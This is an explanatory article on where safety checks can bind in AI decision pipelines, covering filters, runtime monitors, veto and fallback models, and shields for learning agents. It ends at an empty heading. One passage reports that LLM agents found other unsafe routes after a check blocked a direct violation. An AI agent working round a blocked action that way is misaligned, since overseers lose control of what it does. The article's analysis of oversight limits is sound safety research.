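# Where in a decision pipeline an AI safety check can bind

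## What are the stages of a decision, and when does a safety check bind?

A decision pipeline is the series of stages from a problem to an action. Someone frames the problem, gathers information, generates options, narrows them to a few, chooses one, perhaps submits the choice to a final check, and then carries it out. Engineers who study automation have long used a coarser division. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and proposes that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A machine may therefore do nearly all the gathering and analysis while a person keeps the formal power to decide.

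Many safety measures for AI systems sit near the end of the pipeline. For example, a filter checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, or an officer approves a target that software proposed. How much such a measure can prevent depends heavily on what happened in the earlier stages.

### From a route planner to a target list

For example, when a driver asks a phone for the way to the airport, framing turns the request into a problem a computer can solve, usually "find the quickest route". The information stage supplies the road map, speed limits, traffic and closures. Software then generates candidate routes and discards most of them, and the driver picks one of the rest or accepts the top suggestion. Before the execution stage, which is the drive itself, a final check might refuse a route that crosses a flooded road.

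The narrowing stage involves more steps than most drivers realise. *Comparing Alternative Route Planning Techniques* (Li, Cheema and colleagues, 2020) describes one common method. The software finds the quickest route, adds an artificial penalty to every road on it and searches again, so the next result tends to differ. It can then drop routes that overlap too much or contain detours. Volunteers in the study saw at most three routes from each method.

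Some systems remove options even earlier. *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that runs in a working navigation app. For each request, it first shrinks the road network to about 5% of its full size, then generates routes (three, in the experiments) within what is left. The procedure drops candidate routes that are too long compared with the shortest one, overlap with it too much, or lack a long enough stretch of locally optimal road. It then adds back popular roads, roads the user already knows, and highways. Crash risk is not among these criteria. In a week-long trial with 30 million users in each group, about 15% of users left the recommended routes, so for most users the option set (the alternatives still available at a given stage) determined which roads they drove on.

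A learning robot passes through the same stages much faster. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designers frame the task when they write the reward. The robot then repeatedly observes its surroundings, selects an available move and acts. A safety component may check each move before the robot makes it.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns to produce and transform text by training on large amounts of it. This training determines much of what the model is likely to offer. The user's prompt then supplies the immediate problem, and the model generates an answer. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, may then determine whether the user sees the answer.

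*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes a cycle in which an armed force sets goals, identifies and lists targets, carries out attacks and assesses the results. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options for a human who formally decides. It can shape the target list well before anyone approves a strike.

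### Late checks, early limits and binding

A late check is a component or person that receives a proposed action near the end of the pipeline and can pass, refuse or replace it. An early limit constrains the framing, data, training, search or option generation, so some options never come up. Developers of language models use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists the removal of harmful material from training data (an early limit) alongside output filters and human approval (late checks).

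Every late check enforces a specification, which is a written or formal statement of what counts as unsafe. It also has a fallback, which is what the system does after a refusal. The system may do nothing, take a default action or try again.

A check binds on a harm if the harm would have happened in the same pipeline without the check but does not happen with it. The number of refusals is a poor guide to whether a check binds, since a filter could reject a thousand routes a day that no driver would have taken. A check can also bind on one harm and not another. For example, the flood check above may bind on drownings but have no effect on collisions.

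### Four conditions

For a late check to bind on a harm, four things have to hold:

- the checker can see the harm in what it receives;
- it has the power and the time to stop the action;
- its specification covers the harm;
- the fallback is acceptable.

No single source sets out this list, which is one way of ordering requirements that appear separately in work on reinforcement learning, language models and human review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to civilisational catastrophe, comes close to stating half of the list in a passage on authorising dangerous actions, which says reviewers need "sufficient information and a practical ability to refuse or interrupt the action".

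Seeing the harm is difficult, even for something as well documented as road accidents. Suppose a checker rates routes by police crash reports. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, compared ten years of public crash records from California and Virginia with data on cars that braked harder than 3 metres per second squared. Road segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates, and hard braking showed up on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. A checker with only the crash reports would have no direct evidence about most of the segments with hard braking, and it could easily pass a dangerous one that had no reported crashes yet. A second checker would not help if it read the same reports. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that checks that share a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together.

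*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, compared a final release check that received evidence from the earlier stages with one that did not. When only one version was correct, it was the informed one 55 times and the uninformed one twice. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, so the difference came from the evidence the check received. Passing more evidence forward does not help with harms that leave no trace in anything the check could receive.

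A check also needs the power to stop the action. *SAFESHIELD* also examined a version of the pipeline's entry check that could reject a request but not prevent the later stages from running, and concluded that "computing and recording a rejection is insufficient". Plenty of real arrangements resemble this version, such as an alarm that nobody has to answer or a review that arrives after the event, so the experiment is useful even though its result may seem obvious.

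When a safety check acts matters as much as the authority it has. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so a check that examined only the present moment would refuse too late. Their safety component, called a shield, must therefore keep the car out of every state from which the fall is unavoidable. To identify those states, its designers need at least a rough, cautious model of how the car and the road behave.

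Human reviewers face the same limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human review is often impractical because decisions come too fast, as in chat applications with millions of users. Reviewers also tend to trust automated outputs more than they should (automation bias). A reviewer with a formal veto but only four seconds per case probably doesn't have time to work out whether to use it.

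A safety check can enforce only what its specification covers. Alshiekh and colleagues give two sample rules: the level of a water tank should never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, should stay open for at least three seconds. A shield for these rules can enforce them throughout learning and use, provided its model of the environment is sound. It won't prevent the water from being contaminated, because neither rule covers water quality.

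Safety rules for language are hard to write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about key weaknesses in national responses to biological threats. The same answer could help a public-health student or an attacker, so a rule based only on the answer's wording must either help the attacker or refuse the student.

Finally, a refusal has consequences. If the route planner declines to suggest a route, the driver may stay at home, which matters little for a shopping trip but is dangerous for someone having a heart attack. The driver may also set off from memory along the road the planner refused, in which case the check has not bound on the crash. Doing nothing is also not a safe default for a car already at speed, because the car keeps moving.

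### Ten routes, two of them safe

Even a checker that never makes a mistake depends on the options that reach it. Suppose ten routes lead to the airport and two of them are safe. An earlier stage keeps three without regard to safety, so that any three are equally likely to survive. There are 120 ways to choose three routes from ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight unsafe ones. The chance that at least one safe route survives is therefore

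1 − 56/120 = 64/120, or about 53%.

In the other 47% of cases even a perfect checker can only refuse.

Whether that is a good result depends on what happens when the checker refuses all three surviving routes. With no check, a driver who picks blindly among the three takes an unsafe route 80% of the time. A perfect checker that is allowed to replace the driver's choice with a safe survivor reduces this to zero if drivers stay at home after a refusal. If they take one of the three anyway, 47% of trips are still unsafe. Alternatively, the planner could respond to a refusal by picking three more routes from the seven it discarded. The chance that all six are unsafe is 28/210, so the six include a safe route in about 87% of cases.

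With an early limit, the planner removes the eight unsafe routes before it narrows the list, so both safe ones remain and every driver gets a safe trip. This comparison is biased toward the early limit, because it assumes that the planner can judge safety as well at the start as the perfect checker can at the end.

So far the narrowing has been random. Real planners keep the fastest routes, and the fastest routes may also be the unsafe ones. In the worst case the two safe routes are the two slowest:

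| Routes kept | Chance a safe route survives, random narrowing | Same, if the two safe routes are the slowest and the planner keeps the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 53% | 0% |
| 5 | 78% | 0% |
| 8 | 98% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

A longer list helps a great deal when the narrowing is random, but here it doesn't help until it contains almost every route. Even a weaker link between speed and danger makes a safe route less likely to survive. If each safe route is only half as likely as each unsafe one to come up at every pick, the chance that at least one safe route is among the three kept falls from 53% to 33%. But if a safe route is also the fastest, it always survives.

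Evidence from Texas suggests that faster routes are more dangerous on some roads, though the difference in risk varies. Texas A&M Engineering (2022) reported on a study by Dominique Lord and Soheil Sohrabi that covered more than 29,000 road segments between five metropolitan areas. A route that took 8% less time could have a 23% higher risk of a crash. But between Austin and Houston, a trip that took 11% longer lowered the daily probability of a crash by only 1%. The study did not distinguish crashes by severity, so it doesn't show how much serious injury the slower routes would avoid.

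Google announced a partial remedy for its Maps service in 2021. The software would identify which of the fastest routes was least likely to involve hard braking, and recommend it if the arrival time was the same or nearly the same. The company estimated that this could eliminate 100 million hard-braking events a year. Comparing safety among only the fastest routes can therefore be well worth doing, but it cannot recover a safer route that was too slow to make the list. Lord and Sohrabi proposed considering safety earlier, with a planner that adds up the risk along each route from road design, crash history, traffic and weather, and suggests the route with the lowest total. Their design would need live traffic and incident data, and more accurate crash prediction than was available at the time.

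## What can a checker that can only refuse guarantee?

A checker that can only refuse can remove options but cannot add them. Researchers in computer security, control engineering and political economy have each worked out what such a checker can guarantee. Their theorems are exact, but all of them depend on assumptions that real systems can break.

### Refusing until something passes

In the airport example, one possible response to a refusal was to pick new routes. Similarly, when a filter refuses a language model's answer, the model can try again until an answer passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure. Let a be the share of the model's answers that pass. The output then follows the model's own distribution conditioned on passing, so refused answers disappear and every other answer becomes 1/a times as likely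 as before. The procedure needs 1/a draws on average. It shifts the distribution by −log a in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and no other distribution that satisfies the filter is closer to the original. At a = 0.01, the procedure needs 100 draws on average and the shift is about 4.6.

Retrying until an answer passes makes every passing answer more likely by the same factor, so the filter doesn't influence which of them comes out. If the specification has gaps, the filter can therefore block the harms it covers while making others more common. Suppose 60% of a model's answers break the specification, 30% are fine, and 10% do some harm that the specification doesn't cover. If the model stops after a refusal, users get the uncovered harm in 10% of cases. If it retries until an answer passes, they get it in 25%, because 10 of every 40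 passing answers do that harm.

The wait for an accepted output can also be long. When Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small language model, write texts of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accepted only those containing "amazing", about one in 435 passed. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 outputs from another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted a required formal grammar. Some methods shorten the wait. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes one that works token by token and removes each refused token before drawing again. Kim and colleagues instead trained the model toward answers that pass and kept the filter, which raised the passing share from 0.23% to 41.6% with little distortion of the output.

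A real system gives up after some number of tries, N. If the draws are independent and a share p of proposals is acceptable, a checker that makes no mistakes finds an acceptable one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries, and it takes 299 tries to reach 95%. More tries don't help if p = 0.

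Independence is the weak assumption here. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96% of problems. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, had low solve rates on largely the same problems (the two models' rates correlated at 0.80), so switching proposers would help less than if the models failed on different problems.

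Mistakes by the checker impose a separate ceiling. Say it passes a share t of acceptable proposals and a share f of unacceptable ones. By a formula that Iyengar derives, even with unlimited tries the system ends up with an acceptable proposal only with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose again that p = 0.01, and that the checker passes every acceptable proposal and only 5% of the others. The ceiling is about 17%, so about five in six of the proposals the system acts on are unacceptable ones that got past the check. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of odds. A single check multiplies the odds of a correct result by at most t/f, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. The check is powerful, but most of what it passes is still unacceptable because only 1% of the proposals were acceptable to begin with.

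### Monitors that can halt a run

Many systems take a series of actions rather than produce one answer, so a checker has to judge a run before it ends. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has access to the past steps and the proposed one, but not to what the program would do later or might have done instead.

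Schneider showed that any rule a monitor of this kind can enforce must meet three requirements. It must judge each run on its own, which excludes rules about patterns across many runs. If it forbids the beginning of a run, it must also forbid every continuation, because the run might stop before a later step could correct the problem. And every forbidden run must break the rule after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have reason to stop it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties and usually paraphrase them as "nothing bad happens". A rule that something good must eventually happen doesn't qualify, since it might still happen later in any unfinished run.

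One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it halts the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state. In another example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can do nothing.

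A checker that can only refuse cannot enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property because any breach shows up after a finite time, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent a breach, although the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

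The guarantee has a general weakness in that extra refusals never violate a safety property, so a monitor that halts every program at its first step satisfies all such properties. Schneider acknowledges that a rule stricter than necessary still enforces the original one but may also forbid much harmless activity.

The result also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and can always halt the program, and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. In the file example, the designer must identify every way the program could send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deep inside the system. Where the assumptions hold, several monitors together enforce all their rules at once. Shields for learning agents enforce rules of the same class.

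### Monitors that can hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor gains if it can also suppress an action or insert one of its own. They required that the monitor's output always obey the rule and that the monitor not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it.

If the monitor must pass on each action of a lawful run immediately, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, then a monitor that can suppress and insert actions enforces exactly the safety properties, just like one that can only halt. The extra powers don't help because a run can be unlawful so far but become lawful if it continues. If the monitor alters the start of such a run, it spoils the lawful run that would have followed, but if it lets the start through, the run may end there and remain unlawful.

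A monitor that can delay actions can enforce rules that a monitor that can only halt cannot. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where anyone who takes some number of apples must pay for that number, in either order. When a customer takes three apples, a monitor that can only halt cannot respond correctly, because it doesn't know whether payment will follow. An edit automaton, their name for a monitor with all the powers, can hold the action back. If payment for three apples comes next, it releases both actions together. If something else comes next, it issues a warning and the apples stay where they are. In general, the monitor withholds actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them. Ligatti and colleagues used this method to prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can test.

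The gain is large in theory, but it requires that actions can be delayed. A program often needs the result of one action before it can take the next, and Ligatti and colleagues accept that in such interactive cases the stricter standard, which allows no delay, is usually the right one. A monitor also can't insert some actions, for instance because it doesn't have the password.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this line of work to AI agents that use software tools, with a gate that checks each action before it takes irreversible effect. Its example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but the gate must either let the payment through, which can't be undone, or block it, which would ruin runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Such a gate can enforce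 only safety properties, even if it can substitute one action for another. The range of rules a designer can enforce therefore depends heavily on whether actions can be staged. Unlike a car's turn, a draft email or an unsubmitted order can sit in a queue while the monitor waits for the next step.

### Doors that nobody can shut

A halting monitor must be able to stop everything. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory that drops this assumption. The theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown or a lost message. The supervisor follows the sequence of events and decides after each one which controllable events to allow next.

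A supervisor can keep a system within a desired set of behaviours only if no uncontrollable event can take the system out of that set from any point the supervisor lets it reach. Ramadge and Wonham call this condition controllability. They also want the supervised system to be nonblocking, meaning that it can still complete its task from any point it reaches. A supervisor that disables everything would be safe in Schneider's sense but would prevent the system from completing its task.

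Their worked example puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The two must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. The supervisor can shut every door except one, which the cat uses between rooms 1 and 3. Because the supervisor can't stop a cat in room 1 from entering room 3, it must keep the cat out of room 1 whenever the mouse is in room 3. In the least restrictive solution, if the cat leaves its home first, the mouse stays shut in its own room and the cat may roam the other four. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in and the mouse can use three rooms.

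If the desired behaviour isn't controllable, it still has a single largest controllable part, which an algorithm can find when the system has finitely many states. That part may be empty, in which case no pattern of refusals will work and the designers have to change the system itself, for example by fitting a lock to the open door. The calculation can also become unmanageable, because the number of states may grow exponentially with the number of components.

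Supervisors don't combine as safely as Schneider's monitors do. Two supervisors that each leave the system able to finish can block it together. Suppose one check holds the money until the goods arrive, and another holds the goods until the money arrives. The sale can go through under either check alone, but under both it never takes place, although nobody loses money or goods. An organisation that keeps adding safety reviews could have this problem even if every review is sensible.

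### A proposer that knows the fallback

None of these theorems depends on why a proposal reached the checker, but political economists have studied a case in which the reason matters a great deal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local referendum on public spending. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's budget or nothing. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. There is one vote, nobody else can make a proposal, and the setter knows what the voters prefer.

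For example, suppose the options lie on a scale from 0 to 10, with a fallback of 2 if the proposal is refused. A single vetoer likes 5 best and dislikes a miss equally in either direction, while the proposer prefers 10. The vetoer will accept anything from 2 to 8, so the proposer offers 8. The veto has prevented 9 and 10, but the vetoer is no better off than if it had refused, because 8 and the fallback are both three steps from 5.

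| Fallback | Outcome | Steps from the vetoer's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The vetoer has the same formal power in every row, and the outcome depends entirely on what happens after a refusal. "Zero-base" budgeting restarts a programme's funding from zero at each review, and its supporters hoped it would cut spending. Romer and Rosenthal argued that the threat of zero funding could instead strengthen the agencies that write the proposals, at least for programmes that legislators wouldn't dare to close. Their paper is theoretical. They suggested testing the argument on school districts in Oregon, where the fallback depended on a figure from 1916, but had not yet done so.

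If the model holds for safety checks, a better fallback can be worth as much as a better checker. Hospital staff who can return to a competent manual procedure can refuse a doubtful recommendation from software. If that procedure no longer works, they will probably accept recommendations that are only slightly better than the disorder that would follow a refusal.

Repeated proposals can leave voters worse off. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, each of which becomes the new fallback if it passes. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, the setter obtains her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback. This result about legislatures doesn't carry over to a lone checker, who can always refuse anything worse than the current fallback.

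### When the proposer is software

A route planner or a language model may have no aim that conflicts with the checker's, and this changes the result of the agenda-setter model. Suppose the software draws options uniformly at random from the scale between 0 and 10, and draws again after a refusal. The vetoer still accepts anything from 2 to 8, but the accepted options now lie 1.5 steps from its ideal on average, instead of 3. The vetoer does better because the software no longer picks the worst offer the vetoer would accept, as the proposer did in the original model.

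However, much software ranks its options, and ranking restores most of the setter's power. A planner might score routes by speed, with 10 the fastest, and offer the next one down after each refusal. It offers 10, then 9, then 8, which the vetoer accepts. The planner reaches the same outcome as the scheming official without any knowledge of the vetoer or intention to get its way. It needs only permission to retry and a score that conflicts with the vetoer's preferences. If the score had ranked 5 highest, the vetoer would have got the ideal option on the first offer.

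The vetoer has one advantage over the voters in the referendum, because this planner never makes a final offer. A stricter vetoer who refuses everything above 5 will get 5 on the sixth try. But if the system allows only three tries, the same vetoer ends up with the fallback of 2. A limit on retries, which engineers might set just to save computing time, can therefore turn harmless software into something close to a take-it-or-leave-it proposer.

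The evidence from AI agents is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes measurements in which agents found other unsafe ways forward after a check had blocked a direct violation. Agents can do this without being hostile to the check, because an agent trained to finish tasks will tend to look for another way when one is blocked, and some of the remaining ways may be unsafe.

A refusal can also help the agent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested checks that block forbidden actions before execution, on a benchmark that scores the final state of the agent's work. Some of the forbidden actions would have corrupted that state without any visible error, and the agent could not have recovered. Blocking them made the agent safer and raised the number of tasks it completed.

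## Does it matter whether a shield acts before or after a learning agent chooses?

A monitor can halt a program, but a robot in motion has to do something next, so a shield for a learning agent must leave at least one action available at every step. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Designers compute both from the same set of safe states, so both prevent the same harms. However, the shield's position affects what the agent learns and therefore how well it does its task.

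### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

The designers start with a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, at the next step or always. Alshiekh and colleagues give a fuller version of their water-tank example, using a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter per second, and users draw between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's job is to keep the heater's energy use low, and it has to learn by trial and error how energy use depends on the water level.

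Software translates the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the history the rules depend on, such as how long ago the valve last moved. The designers also supply an abstraction, a coarse model of how the level can change. Combining the two gives a game with 602 states, in which the agent sets the valve and an imaginary opponent picks the inflow and outflow within the stated limits.

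*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in a computing magazine, describes how to solve such a game. An algorithm marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the system into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, where the agent can always stay safe. The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in that region.

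For the tank, the worst case after the valve opens is an inflow of 2 litres per second while nobody draws any water:

| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 (overflow) |
| 97 | 99 | 101 (overflow) | |

The shield therefore keeps the valve closed above 93 litres, three seconds before any water could spill. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97, because 99 is still a legal level. A second later it would have to either risk an overflow or close the valve too early, and both break a rule. Similarly, closing the valve near the bottom commits the system to three seconds in which users might draw 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

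Most of the time, opening the valve at 94 would do no harm. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation, so any excess caution comes from the abstraction. If the designers knew that the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, they could let the valve open at 95.

### Who gets the credit for a corrected action?

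A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, a list of the currently available actions. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it raises the question of which action to credit with the reward, which a pre-shield avoids. For example, if the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed, the energy reward that follows results from the closed valve, although the agent chose "open".

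One answer is to credit "open" with the reward anyway. The agent then never needs to learn that opening was unsafe, since in its experience the choice always turned out fine. Another is to punish the agent for the choice, which teaches it to avoid the action but doesn't guarantee that it will. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that in both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a small grid while another robot circled the centre. Every shielded version was safe, but only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path. Versions that used punishment or listed only one action took a worse route.

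Learning algorithms that normally settle on a good policy still do so behind a shield if the shield corrects actions by a fixed rule and the agent can observe the shield's internal state. At 50 litres, the same choice can have different results depending on whether the valve is free to move or still in its three-second hold, and an agent that observes only the water level can't distinguish the two cases.

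### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on methods with hard safety guarantees and sorts the methods into masking, replacement and projection, according to how they change the agent's actions. Masking is pre-shielding, while replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a fixed fail-safe action, and projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

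Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, which usually lies at the edge of the safe set, so the agent's experience concentrates there. Random replacement spreads the experience over all the safe actions. Masking keeps the agent's own way of exploring but limits it to the safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration, and the same set of safe states throughout. All the shielded agents stayed safe. On average, replacement gave the best performance on the drone. The averages hide a good deal of variation, as the drone's rewards after training show for three of the algorithms (values closer to zero are better, and the agents received no punishment for corrected actions):

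| Learning algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.90 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |

Each method does best in one row. The unshielded agents in the first two rows had violation rates of about 95%, but the one in the third row had no violations and earned the best reward. This table alone gives a designer little reason to prefer one method in general.

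The two methods differed more clearly in how often they intervened. With both PPO variants, TD3 and SAC, projection changed the agent's action at least twice as often as random replacement did. With SAC, projection changed it in 52% of steps and random replacement in 5%. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projecting an action onto the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can nearly trap the system.

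How designers assign credit when the shield replaces an action can matter more than which method they pick. For PPO with discrete actions and random replacement, punishing unsafe proposals gave a reward of −0.11, and the trained agent needed almost no corrections. Crediting the executed safe action instead gave −0.42, and the shield had to correct 82% of steps. PPO assumes its training data come from its own current policy, which isn't true when the shield picks the action. SAC can learn from actions it did not choose, and its results were nearly the same either way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the shield's action. On this evidence, that advice is sound for algorithms like SAC but bad for PPO.

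The amount of computation also depends on the method. A mask over discrete actions requires a safety test for every action, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. Replacement with a fail-safe controller needs only one safe action, regardless of how many actions are available. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at each step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave that problem without a solution. They advise against projection unless the designers already have a suitable controller.

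These results come from two simple tasks and may understate how well masking can perform. No method existed for masking continuous actions, so the team devised one, which works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range. Otherwise, the mask also removes safe actions.

### Does safety cost performance?

A shield need not make an agent worse at its task, although engineers often assume it will. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails, if it trains behind a perfect filter and keeps that filter afterwards. A perfect filter changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever.

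Any policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, and the filter doesn't alter a policy that was already safe, so the best result with the filter is the best result that any safe policy can achieve. An unrestricted agent might still do better by taking risks, but the theorem shows that a perfect filter causes no loss beyond what requiring safety already causes. The theorem assumes that every training run starts in a safe state and that the environment's rules don't change.

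Perfect filters are hard to build because the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues used a simulated car benchmark with more than 40, and tested two approximations with five training runs each. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. The other had no violations. It simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a stop.

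Agents trained behind either filter matched or beat the standard methods on reward. The gain was largest when the car had to circle quickly inside a walled square, where an unfiltered agent wastes much of its training on crashes. When the car only had to drive to a goal, the shortest path was often safe already, so the filter made less difference to how fast the agent learned.

Even an imperfect shield can help an agent learn. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents playing the submarine game Seaquest learned faster and scored higher with a suboptimal shield than with none. In a second task, controlling a mine pump, the agents that learned fast were those whose shield strictly enforced a rule to switch on the pump when the water was high. That rule happened to agree with the reward, so enforcing it in effect gave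 the agents part of the solution, which enforcing a rule that conflicts with the reward would not do.

### Adding the shield after training

The theorem covers agents that train with the filter in place. If the shield is added only after training, the agent has learned to act in a world where its choices always take effect. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid, then placed new obstacles on the route it had learned. Without a shield, the agent crashed into them. With a shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop", it reached an obstacle and stayed there indefinitely because it kept proposing the same move.

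Jin and colleagues then built a shield that looks ahead. When the shield finds that the agent's plan will become unsafe, it simulates the next few moves with the shield active, temporarily updates the agent's estimates of which moves are good, and lets the agent choose again. With the shortest lookahead, the agent still got stuck. Looking one step further let it find a way round, on a path about 6% longer than the best one. This took 1.15 seconds of computing per move, compared with 0.72 for an agent retrained on the new grid. An even longer lookahead shortened the path slightly but raised the time to 1.76 seconds.

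The simple shield did better in a second grid, where a gate on the agent's usual route stayed closed until the third step. Stopping in front of the gate was the best policy, and the retrained agent, which took a detour, needed 35% more steps. But the simple shield succeeded only because the gate opened soon. Both grids had fewer than 50 cells, so the computing times are little help in predicting those for a real robot, although an agent could get stuck the same way in a grid of any size.

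Oh and colleagues mention similar trouble in earlier work on control systems, where a controller designed without regard to its filter kept triggering it and oscillated at the edge of the safe region. If a shield has to act after the agent chooses, its fallback needs to take the task into account. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that lets the user choose the fallback. It can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

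### When no action is safe

A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. The tank's specification is realizable because an open valve always lets in at least as much water as users can draw. If users could draw 2 litres per second, the level might fall even with the valve open, and the winning region would be empty. The designers would have to fit a larger inlet pipe or accept a weaker specification.

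Many real tasks are like this. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves wildly, so an absolute shield might never let it take off. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s, over the next h steps, as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1),

where the sum covers every state s′ that might come next, P is the probability of reaching it, and m is the lowest probability of disaster that the agent could achieve from there if it cared only about safety. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If there are none, it allows only the least risky.

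The definition has a weakness, because m is calculated as if the agent will be careful from now on, and the shield repeats that assumption at every step. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of disaster over four steps, and a shortcut carries a 6% risk each time. The shield allows the shortcut at every step because 6% is under the limit, but an agent that takes it all four times runs a total risk of about 22%. A shield could instead track the risk already taken, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that such schemes are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious.

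The same article reports a test in which a simulated drone had to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind. An unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps moved the path slightly further from the walls, and the agent learned faster and received more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, the agent took a long detour around the building and received a lower reward. This fits Oh and colleagues' theorem, which compares the filtered agent only with policies that never fail.

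### What the shield takes on trust

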